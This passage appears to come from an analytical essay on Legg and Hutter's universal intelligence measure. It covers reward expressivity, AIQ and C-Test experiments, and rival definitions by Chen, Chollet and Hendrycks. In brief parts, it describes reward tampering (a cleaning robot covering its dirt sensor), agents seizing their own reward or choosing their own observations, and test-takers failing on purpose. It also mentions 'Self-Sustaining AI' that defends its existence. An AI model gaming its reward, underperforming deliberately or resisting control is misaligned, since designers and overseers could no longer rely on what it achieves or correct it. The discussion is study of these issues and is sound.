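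Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward can express. This common kind of reward depends only on the present step. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and may use only a Markov reward, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sets.

In a version of one of their examples, Bob walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which colour goes where. Together, the two policies she accepts use each combination of room and button once. So do the two she rejects, which are always pressing red and always pressing blue. The two pairs therefore have the same combined value. If both accepted policies have the maximum value, both rejected ones must too, so Alice cannot make only the accepted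 ones best.

Abel and colleagues give another example, in which Bob should cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They found an efficient method that either produces a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists.

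These limits do not apply to Legg and Hutter's framework, because each reward can depend on the whole history. The environment can reward Bob in the second room only if he presses a different colour from the one he pressed in the first. On the grid, it can reward each step in the same direction as the first. Abel and colleagues also showed that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This does not limit Legg and Hutter's framework either, since every environment in E has its own reward rule.

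Other limits remain, and Bowling and colleagues worked out what they are. They describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of lotteries between histories. If reward may depend on the whole history, it can express any such goal that meets four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in economics:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one ranks higher or they rank equally.
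- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: if A ranks above B, then a chance of A ranks above the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under these conditions there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and the goal amounts to making the expected number as high as possible. The reward for each step is then the change in u:

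reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

Suppose a delivery robot's history has a utility of 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first parcel, still 0.3 after a detour, and 1 after the second parcel. The rewards are the changes in utility, 0.3, 0 and 0.7, which add up to the final utility of 1.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Adding a given step to the front of any two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. The two-room task breaks this condition, because pressing red in the first room reverses which button is better in the second.

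A goal that limits an average can break the independence condition. Suppose a taxi's owner wants the highest average fare, provided that the average safety margin is at least 0. Plan A earns 3 with a margin of 1, and plan B earns 5 with a margin of −1, so the owner must choose A over B. Plan C earns nothing and has a margin of 3. Tossing a coin each day between A and C earns 1.5 on average with a margin of 2, and tossing a coin between B and C earns 2.5 with a margin of 1. Both mixtures meet the safety condition, so the owner prefers the one with B. No reward can express this goal, even one that depends on the whole history, because total reward is calculated separately for each history, while the owner's condition applies to the average over many histories.

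Bowling and colleagues also discuss a goal that penalises risk. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward cannot express this goal, but a reward that depends on the earlier result can. People who think that two values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared reject completeness instead, so a single number cannot represent their preferences.

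Legg and Hutter's framework adds limits of its own. Its rewards cannot be negative, so an environment that has rewarded an agent for arranging a shelf of vases cannot take the reward back when one breaks. It has to give the reward later or in instalments. Some goals about an endless future cannot be expressed even with delayed rewards. One example is the goal of pressing a button only finitely many times. However long the agent has run, it could still succeed or fail, so no running total of rewards can separate every success from every failure.

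Reward can express a very wide range of goals, though not everything that people might reasonably call a goal. The range is widest when the environment retains its full history, but this also makes learning harder. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to compute a reward that depends on that history.

### Who controls the reward

An agent can earn a high reward without achieving the goal that the reward was meant to express. For example, a cleaning robot might get its reward from a dirt sensor. Over its lifetime, it can earn 0.6 by cleaning or 0.95 by covering the sensor on the first day. Legg and Hutter's formula treats the sensor as part of the environment and covering it as another way to earn reward. A robot that covers the sensor therefore scores higher than one that cleans, even though it is useless to a designer who wants clean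 rooms. Researchers call this reward tampering, and it is a practical concern for developers who train AI models on rewards.

Legg and Hutter concede that reward for particular agents is not part of the universe itself. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, and in humans the interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. Although this suggests that the reward belongs in the agent, an agent with complete control over its reward could set it to the maximum and leave it there, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. Every such agent could get a perfect score, which would make the measure meaningless.

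Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it would be more accurate to have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and sends the reward. They included the goal system in the environment for simplicity. Separating it would also remove the odd requirement that the universe itself limit an agent's total reward, because only the goal system would have to do so. Separation would not stop the cleaning robot from covering the sensor unless the goal system could monitor the room in a way the robot couldn't interfere with. The robot couldn't interfere with Russell and Subramanian's utility function, because that function exists only in the designer's analysis.

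### Agents with other aims

One can also replace the reward with a utility function over histories and keep most of the theory, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does with AIXI. The original AIXI is then a special case, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes as the agent whose utility for each history is the latest reward.

An agent of this kind could, for example, value the number of diamonds its camera has shown. It would have no interest in a reward button, but it might be satisfied with a picture of diamonds held in front of the camera. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations. They argued that an agent seeking reward and an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations would both use the box.

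They made an exception for the knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau also described in 2011. This agent ignores reward and tries to learn as much as it can about which environment it is in. It has little use for the box, because it learns nothing new from observations it has chosen itself. In a later version, which Orseau developed with Tor Lattimore and Hutter, the agent chooses the action that it expects to change its beliefs most. Suppose one button tosses a coin that the agent knows is fair, and another opens a drawer that is equally likely to be full or empty. The two results are equally unpredictable, but the agent would learn nothing about its environment from the toss and one bit from opening the drawer, so it opens the drawer.

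A knowledge-seeking agent treats a reward as another observation, so it may discover where the reward is and never return to collect it. If its initial beliefs are symmetric between rewards and punishments, it scores 0 on Alexander and Hutter's measure, the same as a rock. This agent is a stronger objection to Υ than the bored child, because it acts only to learn how its environment works, which is much of what a reward-seeking agent must do to succeed.

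### Agents that receive their goals directly

An examiner who can state a goal in a form the agent understands does not need a reward to convey it. A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal and the history as inputs and uses both to choose its actions. The examiner can therefore change the goal without changing the agent, which partly separates ability from willingness.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent of this kind must contain a lot of information about its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its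 longest sequence. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

The proof uses the agent's choices to recover what it knows. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time. We offer the agent a choice between two goals and tell it to signal its choice with its first action. Under one goal, the door must open at most k times in 50 pushes, and under the other, it must open more than k times. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 14 or less and "at most k" when k is 15 or more. It switches at 15 out of 50, so we can estimate that the door opens 30% of the time without pushing it ourselves. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. If P is the true probability, the error in each estimate is at most

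√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.3, n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. This margin of error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, so success at longer goals requires more accurate knowledge. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step. To open a door at the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to work.

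Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. An agent that randomises must therefore still learn about its environment, though its choices give a less accurate model. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes.

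These theorems are relevant to Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation. They show that successful behaviour across many goals carries the same information as a model, but not that the agent has a separate model inside it or consults one when it acts. A look-up table of the best actions would satisfy the theorem too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, covering everything from learned simulators to a policy that contains a model only implicitly. The theorems concern an agent that already performs well in one environment, while Legg and Hutter's agents begin without knowing which environment they are in.

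Guarantees for every goal are also hard to keep as goals get longer. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any fixed fraction of the best possible performance, an imperfect policy of a certain kind will fall below that fraction on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% as often as the best agent does 37% as well over 100 steps and less than 1% as well over 500.

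The result is narrower than its label, "general agents are not universal", suggests. It covers only policies that always choose the same action for a given goal and present state. An agent with no other memory cannot keep track of which subgoals it has completed, so its failure on long sequences is unsurprising. The result also allows goals of any depth, so it is compatible with good performance on every goal up to some fixed depth, which is what Richens and colleagues assume.

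Lu and colleagues suggest checking which parts of an environment an agent understands instead of requiring a guarantee for the whole environment. They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at points where their method had certified the agent's knowledge, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at points that had failed the check. The examiner must know the true probabilities, or have good estimates of them, so the method suits a simulator better than an unfamiliar building.

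An agent doesn't need guaranteed success to score well on Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Υ is a weighted average that gives complex tasks less weight, so an agent can fail at many of them without losing much. But a long task can be simple. It takes only a few more bits to specify doing something a million times than doing it once, so an agent whose small errors build up can lose a good deal of its score.

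### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent agent might want to cure diseases or to count grains of sand.

In Legg and Hutter's definition, an environment can reward curing diseases or counting grains of sand, and its weight depends on the length of its program, not on whether the task is worthwhile. Someone who believes that intelligence includes choosing good goals will therefore reject the definition, and a high score for an agent that counts sand efficiently would not change their mind.

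The formula gives the highest scores to agents that pursue reward, so an agent that wants something else will usually score lower, however capable it is. Alexander and Hutter observe that ignoring the sign of the score would fit Bostrom's thesis better, since an agent that wanted punishment could then count as intelligent. A measure that fully fit the thesis would have to score each agent by its success at its own goals. This would require a way to identify those goals and to prevent an agent from getting a perfect score by wanting only what would happen anyway.

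Versions of AIXI with a utility function give the thesis some support. One can replace the function without changing the agent's beliefs or planning method, and a best policy still exists for a wide class of functions. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power could therefore combine the same abilities with many different goals. Goals and abilities may be harder to separate in an animal or a trained network, where the same learning process shapes both.

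A high Υ also does not show what an agent ultimately wants. An agent that valued only blue stones might collect every available reward if it believed it could later exchange them for stones. Its policy could be the same as that of an agent that wanted reward for its own sake, and the two would then have the same score.

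## Tests built from the definition

Nobody can calculate Υ, but researchers can estimate it by testing an agent in a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter left this as the main challenge for future work. A test already existed for the simpler problem of prediction, and they used a table to show how that test relates to universal intelligence.

| | Ideal agent | Test or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
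| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

In a passive environment, an agent's actions don't affect what it observes next, so the agent only has to predict. Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to predict. AIXI extends this method to environments that respond to actions, and universal intelligence extends the C-Test in the same way.

### The C-Test

José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published the C-Test in 1998. Its questions look like those in an ordinary IQ test, but each has a complexity score. In questions that use letters, the alphabet wraps around, so "a" follows "z".

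| Complexity | Sequence | Answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, _ | m | Each letter is three places after the last |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g | a, z, y, x alternates with a, c, e, g |
| 13 | a, y, w, _, w, u, w, u, s | y | Each group of three starts two places before the last group |

The scores use a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity called Kt, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Suppose a 20-bit program produces a sequence in 1,024 (2^10) steps, so its Kt is 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program would have a lower Kt only if it finished in fewer than 32 steps, and no program of 30 bits or more could have a lower Kt. That leaves a finite number of programs to run for a limited time, so a computer can find the lowest Kt.

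The C-Test includes only questions with one explanation that is much simpler than the rest. For example, an elaborate formula can continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, but a much simpler rule gives 10. This restriction also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. Legg and Hutter thought people's results on the test were reasonable. They objected mainly that the test is passive, and remarked that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

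A high score also may not indicate intelligence. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could do well on IQ tests. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) concludes that such programs could do well on C-Tests too.

### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test for active environments, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They draw N programs at random, use each as an environment, and average the agent's results:

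AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, p), summed over the N programs p in the sample

Here V(π, p) is the reward the agent actually earned in one trial. The formula omits the weight 2^(−K(μ)) because shorter programs already turn up more often in the sample. Not having to calculate K(μ) saves a great deal of computing. To find the complexity of one 15-symbol program, the C-Test's designers had to run more than two trillion programs. But nobody knows the complexity of any environment in the AIQ test, only the length of one program that produces it.

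The reference machine runs a programming language called BF. Its eight symbols are instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and repeating. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and another symbol marks the end of a program. In each round, the machine receives the agent's recent actions and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation.

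A three-symbol program, for example, can read an action, write it out as the reward and end. With five actions, the lowest action then gives a reward of −100 and the highest a reward of 100. If all ten symbols are equally likely, this program comes up about once in a thousand draws, and any particular six-symbol program about once in a million.

Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore allowed 1,000 computing steps per round and discarded programs that took longer. About 90% of programs finished in time. Legg and Veness also discarded programs that never read the agent's actions or never wrote anything.

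They could not check whether a program kept its total reward below 1, as Υ requires, so they gave every trial a fixed number of rounds and counted all rounds equally. They considered discounting later rewards, but that would have given the least weight to the rounds in which the agent had learned most. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0, as it does under symmetric weights.

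### How the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and another, called Freq, ignored its observations and usually chose the action with the best average reward so far. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The sixth was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011). MC-AIXI predicts from a limited stretch of recent history instead of a mixture of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of considering every one. Schaul and colleagues report that an early version learned to play several simple games reasonably well, including tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man.

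In trials of 100,000 rounds, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the three versions of Q-learning from most advanced to simplest, then Freq, then the random agent. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation, was tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In shorter trials, the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. The top-ranked agent therefore depends on the chosen trial length. This is a weakness of the approximation, since Υ has no such setting.

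In the long trials, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. This was the first experimental support for the kind of ranking that Legg and Hutter had argued for without calculating any scores. However, all the learning agents learned from reward, and researchers already knew which were more sophisticated. The experiment shows that the measure can put related programs in a sensible order, but it offers little help with comparing a program to a rat or a person.

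The sample also suggests that favoring short programs doesn't limit the test to trivial environments, at least on this machine. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. But a significant share had 20 or more, and they couldn't understand many of the programs with about 30.

### Repeating the experiment

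In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the test with new samples of programs. At 100,000 rounds, Freq and the three versions of Q-learning scored about one point lower than in the original results. MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower, with a margin of error of 1.8, but at 1,000 rounds it scored 3.5 points higher. Vadinský did not know the settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, which could explain the difference. Ranked by their best scores, the agents stayed in the same order.

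He then tried 840 settings of MC-AIXI. At 100,000 rounds, versions that planned only one round ahead averaged about 40, and those that planned two to five rounds ahead averaged about 49. This supports Legg and Hutter's claim that agents that look beyond the next reward should rank higher. Among the better planners that explored less as they gained experience, those with the shortest memory averaged 52 and those with longer memories averaged 50. As with agents that keep a table, the longer memories may have slowed learning.

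Vadinský did not reproduce Legg and Veness's finding that results were similar with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols on the tape. The number of symbols also set the number of actions, and with more actions, every agent except Freq scored lower and the agents' ranking changed. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggested that he might have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol machine. If so, the changed ranking reflects the tuning more than any difference in the agents' potential.

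In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the AIQ test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and reference machine. The differences between agents were small, which he thought might mean the environments were not complex enough. In a review the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still considered AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence.

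Newer learning methods have not clearly outscored older ones on the AIQ test. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two agents that learn with neural networks. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, but with little training the agents differed greatly. Neural networks are most useful when there is a lot to perceive, and an agent in the AIQ test usually observes a single symbol, so the test can miss much of what makes a learning method powerful. The definition includes environments with far richer observations, but a sample of short programs rarely contains them.

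### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would work for any person, animal or machine, at any speed, and give a usable score whenever the examiner stopped it. They thought that sampling environments by the weights in Υ would waste most of the examiner's time. By their estimate, about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have 95% of the weight. They also doubted that an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them.

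Choosing more complex environments would not solve this, because an agent may see only the simple part of one. Suppose an environment becomes complicated only if the agent begins with one particular sequence of 20 left and right moves. The environment's program is long, but an agent that moves at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the complicated part.

They therefore restricted the environments. An agent must always be able to affect its later rewards within a set number of actions. This excludes environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and any in which one mistake makes further reward impossible. Unless the scoring gives credit for losing later, it also excludes draughts, which has positions where every move loses. They measured complexity with a version of Kt that counts the environment's slowest response, so that agents don't have to wait too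 long for the next observation.

The test starts with simple environments and moves to harder ones as the agent succeeds. According to *AIXI-style IQ tests*, an online summary, extra rules stop an agent from failing hard exercises on purpose to get easy ones. To save time, the test departs from Υ by leaving out environments with fatal mistakes. The summary's defence is that agents take much longer to learn games in which they can die. A reader of the summary objected that an agent designed to score well would never learn to consider the possibility of death.

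Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also disagreed with Legg and Hutter about whether the definition or the test should come first. In their view, a general and formal test provides a definition, but a definition need not provide a test. Their restrictions on the test, such as leaving out fatal mistakes, would then change what intelligence means as well as making the test more convenient.

### People against a simple program

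The following year, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to Q-learning and to 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person took a test of seven exercises, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests.

Each exercise used between three and nine coloured squares, with moves that led from one to another. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeated a fixed sequence of moves around the squares, leaving positive or negative rewards. The player could see both characters but did not know which was which. Plain symbols stood for them so that people could not use what they already knew about an image such as a skull and crossbones. An exercise lasted 20 to 80 moves, and a whole test had 350 moves, which took roughly 23 minutes at four seconds a move.

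Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, though the link between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and decided that the test was not general enough. They had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar exercises, which gave it an advantage. They also blamed the greater weight given to simple environments, which leave little room for rich interaction, and proposed giving more weight to environments that require social skills or build on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness instead suspected that the exercises had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

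The experiment is weak evidence against Υ. Good and Evil ignored what the player did, and the seven exercises covered a tiny range of environments and counted equally. But Legg and Hutter had wondered whether some learning algorithms might match a person on Υ. If a much broader test gave the same result, they could accept it and conclude that people are less generally intelligent than they seem. Most people would instead conclude that Υ leaves out part of intelligence, and Carnap's standard of similarity would give them good reason to.

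### Games and language models

Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. The test would draw games at random from those expressible in a language written for describing games, with shorter and faster ones more likely. The examiner could stop at any time, and a larger sample would give a more accurate score.

They would also divide each test into a practice period and a scored period, and let the agent choose when to switch within its time budget. The two maze programs that took 5 and 50 trials to discover what earned reward could then get the same score. This separates working out what the task is from doing it well, but it leaves out part of what Υ measures, because an agent under Υ loses reward while it learns.

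Tests for language models draw on different parts of this tradition. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, keeps the mathematics of complexity. It uses prediction and compression to test leading AI models on problems of increasing complexity, without relying on questions and expected answers written for humans. Like the C-Test, it provides little evidence of whether a model can explore an environment that responds to its actions.

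ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps the interaction. It puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the aim, much as Legg and Hutter's agents do. But people designed the games and made sure that other people could solve them, and the score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need. Υ uses neither human performance nor human judgement about which games are worth playing. An agent that learns these games as quickly as a person has shown a skill that people recognise as intelligent, but the result doesn't estimate how well it would do across all computable environments.

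## Definitions of intelligence that do without an agent

The AIQ test and ARC-AGI-3 require a system that acts, but several rival definitions of intelligence do not. They measure how well a system predicts, how efficiently it learns or which abilities it has. A program that only predicts text is a good test case for these definitions. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to each character that could come next. It has no tools, keeps no notes between texts and receives no reward. Language models start out much like this, before developers train them further and connect them to tools.

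### Intelligence as prediction

In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression, which amounts to a test of prediction. A compressor can store a character in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. A character given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one given 1/16 takes 4, so better predictions make a smaller file. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1 because they can also use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument. The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, originally rewarded programs that compressed a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. The extract would take up about 19 megabytes at 1.5 bits per character and about 12.5 at 1 bit.

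This test scores only probabilities, so it involves no agent, but the argument that it measures intelligence does. According to Legg and Hutter, a machine fails the Turing test when it produces a sentence that would be improbable coming from a person. A program that predicts dialogue extremely well can tell which sentences are probable, so it could pass. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed, and take it as proof that the statistics of an enormous amount of text are enough to predict language convincingly. But to hold a conversation, a predictor also needs a rule for choosing which sentence to send. That rule gives it a policy, which is all that Legg and Hutter require of an agent.

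Legg and Hutter also doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general AI. They pointed out that a young child knows a good deal about how to interact with the world, but this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia.

Legg and Hutter's own framework can represent prediction as a task. The environment sends one character at a time, and each action is a guess at the next character. Suppose there are 100 rounds and each right guess earns a reward of 0.01. The Two Coins Game has this form, since guesses don't affect the coins. If the text predictor always guesses the character to which it assigns the highest probability, it has a policy and therefore a universal intelligence value.

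Suppose the characters alternate between 0 and 1. The predictor learns the pattern almost at once and earns nearly 1. A slightly longer program describes an environment that sends the same characters but rewards wrong guesses. The predictor still guesses correctly in that environment, so it earns almost nothing. If the two environments had equal weight, the predictor would average about 0.5, the same as an agent that guesses at random. An agent that learned from its rewards would earn nearly 1 in both. Yet a definition based on prediction alone would rank this agent and the predictor equally, because both can predict the next character.

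The example shows what Legg and Hutter meant when they wrote that success takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They were criticising a test by W. D. Smith that adds up a system's scores on a series of set problems, but the remark applies equally to compression.

### Benefiting from predictions

Chen considers prediction more basic than achieving goals, because a system that could not foresee the results of its actions could only act at random. But if prediction alone were enough, a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent, and two people who both foresaw rain would rank as equals even if only one took an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

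Chen discusses another difficulty, which arises when a predictor can choose where to be. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains work to minimise surprise. If intelligence were the ability to do this, an intelligent creature would do best to stay in a dark room where nothing happens. Someone who predicted 99% of events there would count as more intelligent than someone who predicted 80% of events in a busy street.

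Requiring a benefit solves these problems by reintroducing an agent. Chen divides the ability to benefit into proposing possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. A system that does both chooses actions in pursuit of something it values. Chen's definition still differs from Legg and Hutter's by requiring the benefit to come from the prediction. Under Υ, an agent that finds the right action by luck gets the same reward as one that foresaw the result, although such luck should matter less over many environments.

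Chen does not explain how to combine accuracy and benefit into one score. In one example, two people foresee the same good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses in advance and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen considers the press owner more intelligent, which seems right because the predictions were identical. The comparison is much less clear between a poor forecaster who profits from every forecast and an excellent one who rarely profits.

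Chen's objections to Legg and Hutter's definition are weaker than Chen's own proposal. Chen classes it as a definition based on adaptation to the environment, and finds it simple but too broad. For example, it might count tardigrades as intelligent because these microscopic animals survive freezing and high pressure. Chen also argues that it undervalues planning, because it is based on how an agent responds to its present surroundings. These objections partly apply to the informal definition, but the formula largely avoids them. A tardigrade survives freezing because of its body, and its behaviour would earn little reward in most computable environments. Planning raises an agent's score, as in the playground slide example. Chen is right that nobody can test a system in every environment, which Legg and Hutter accept.

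The text predictor fails Chen's definition because it gains nothing from its predictions. It also lacks what Chen calls spontaneous prediction, working out possible futures without a prompt and revising them as new information arrives. Chen says the same of the AI agents that businesses now use, and concludes that they are not intelligent. That conclusion is hard to defend for a model that plans a day's work with tools and changes the plan when a step fails.

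### Intelligence as efficient learning

A text predictor may owe its skill mainly to the amount it has read. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that a definition of intelligence should allow for this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses the central idea as a ratio, which one can write roughly as

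intelligence = speed of acquiring skills / (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

Chollet's full version uses algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity.

Chollet looks past performance because developers can make a program skilled at a task without giving it general abilities. In 1973 Allen Newell pointed out that chess involves planning, several kinds of learning and other general abilities. People do use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without most of them, and Chollet argues that its designers had learned only how to build a machine for chess and similar games. He makes a similar argument about OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. If a professional needed ten years of play to reach the same level, the program used 4,500 times as much experience.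 It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Υ partly captures this kind of efficiency, since an agent loses reward while it is learning. But Υ doesn't measure anything that happened before the agent's first action. Suppose one agent learns its tasks with a 1,000-bit program, and another behaves identically because its designers stored a million bits of answers in it. Both have the same policy, so they have the same Υ. Chollet's measure would score the learner higher. It would also place Block's giant look-up table near the bottom, because all the table's skill is prior knowledge.

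Chollet's definition does not require a learner to want anything or to act on its own initiative. It still depends on goals because it refers to skill, and a system can be skilled at a task only by some standard of success, which the examiner sets. Chollet also limits the tasks to those within human experience. He does not consider competence at every task one could tackle in our universe a reasonable aim for AI, so he gives up the generality that Legg and Hutter wanted most.

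The text predictor does badly by this measure. If it reads a trillion words to reach a level of language skill that a person reaches after a hundred million, it has needed 10,000 times as much text. Treating the finished program as the learner does not help, because whatever it learned from its reading then counts as prior knowledge. The predictor might do better at learning within a single text. If the text introduces an invented language with a few examples and the predictor continues it correctly, it has learned something new from very little experience.

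Chen objects that under Chollet's definition, intelligence would decline with age, because children learn some things more efficiently than adults do. Chen also notes that learning curves can cross. One student may quickly master 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Comparing them requires choosing when to measure, much as comparing agents by discounted reward requires choosing a discount rate. Chen's objection that the definition assumes unlimited data and prior knowledge seems mistaken, because the definition gives less credit for skill that required more of either. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, sensibly doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it.

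### Profiles of abilities

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI with at least the range of mental abilities of "a well-educated adult", and at least as much skill in each. They start from people because people are the only known example of general intelligence. They test ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over many decades by studying how people's results on different mental tests vary together.

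The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models that newer models have overtaken. The last column gives estimated scores for an ideal text predictor. These estimates are generous because some of the knowledge and reasoning questions use pictures.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Ideal text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
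| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 55% |

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that can read a very long text may appear to remember last week's work because someone has pasted it in, and a search tool can hide unreliable recall. Under Υ, both would count as ordinary ways to earn reward.

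*A Definition of AGI* treats autonomy separately. It places an AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence in another category, "Self-Sustaining AI", which may arrive before or after AGI. It also cites *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind that grades systems by performance percentiles. That proposal also rates autonomy separately from capability, so a very capable system can still be used as a simple tool.

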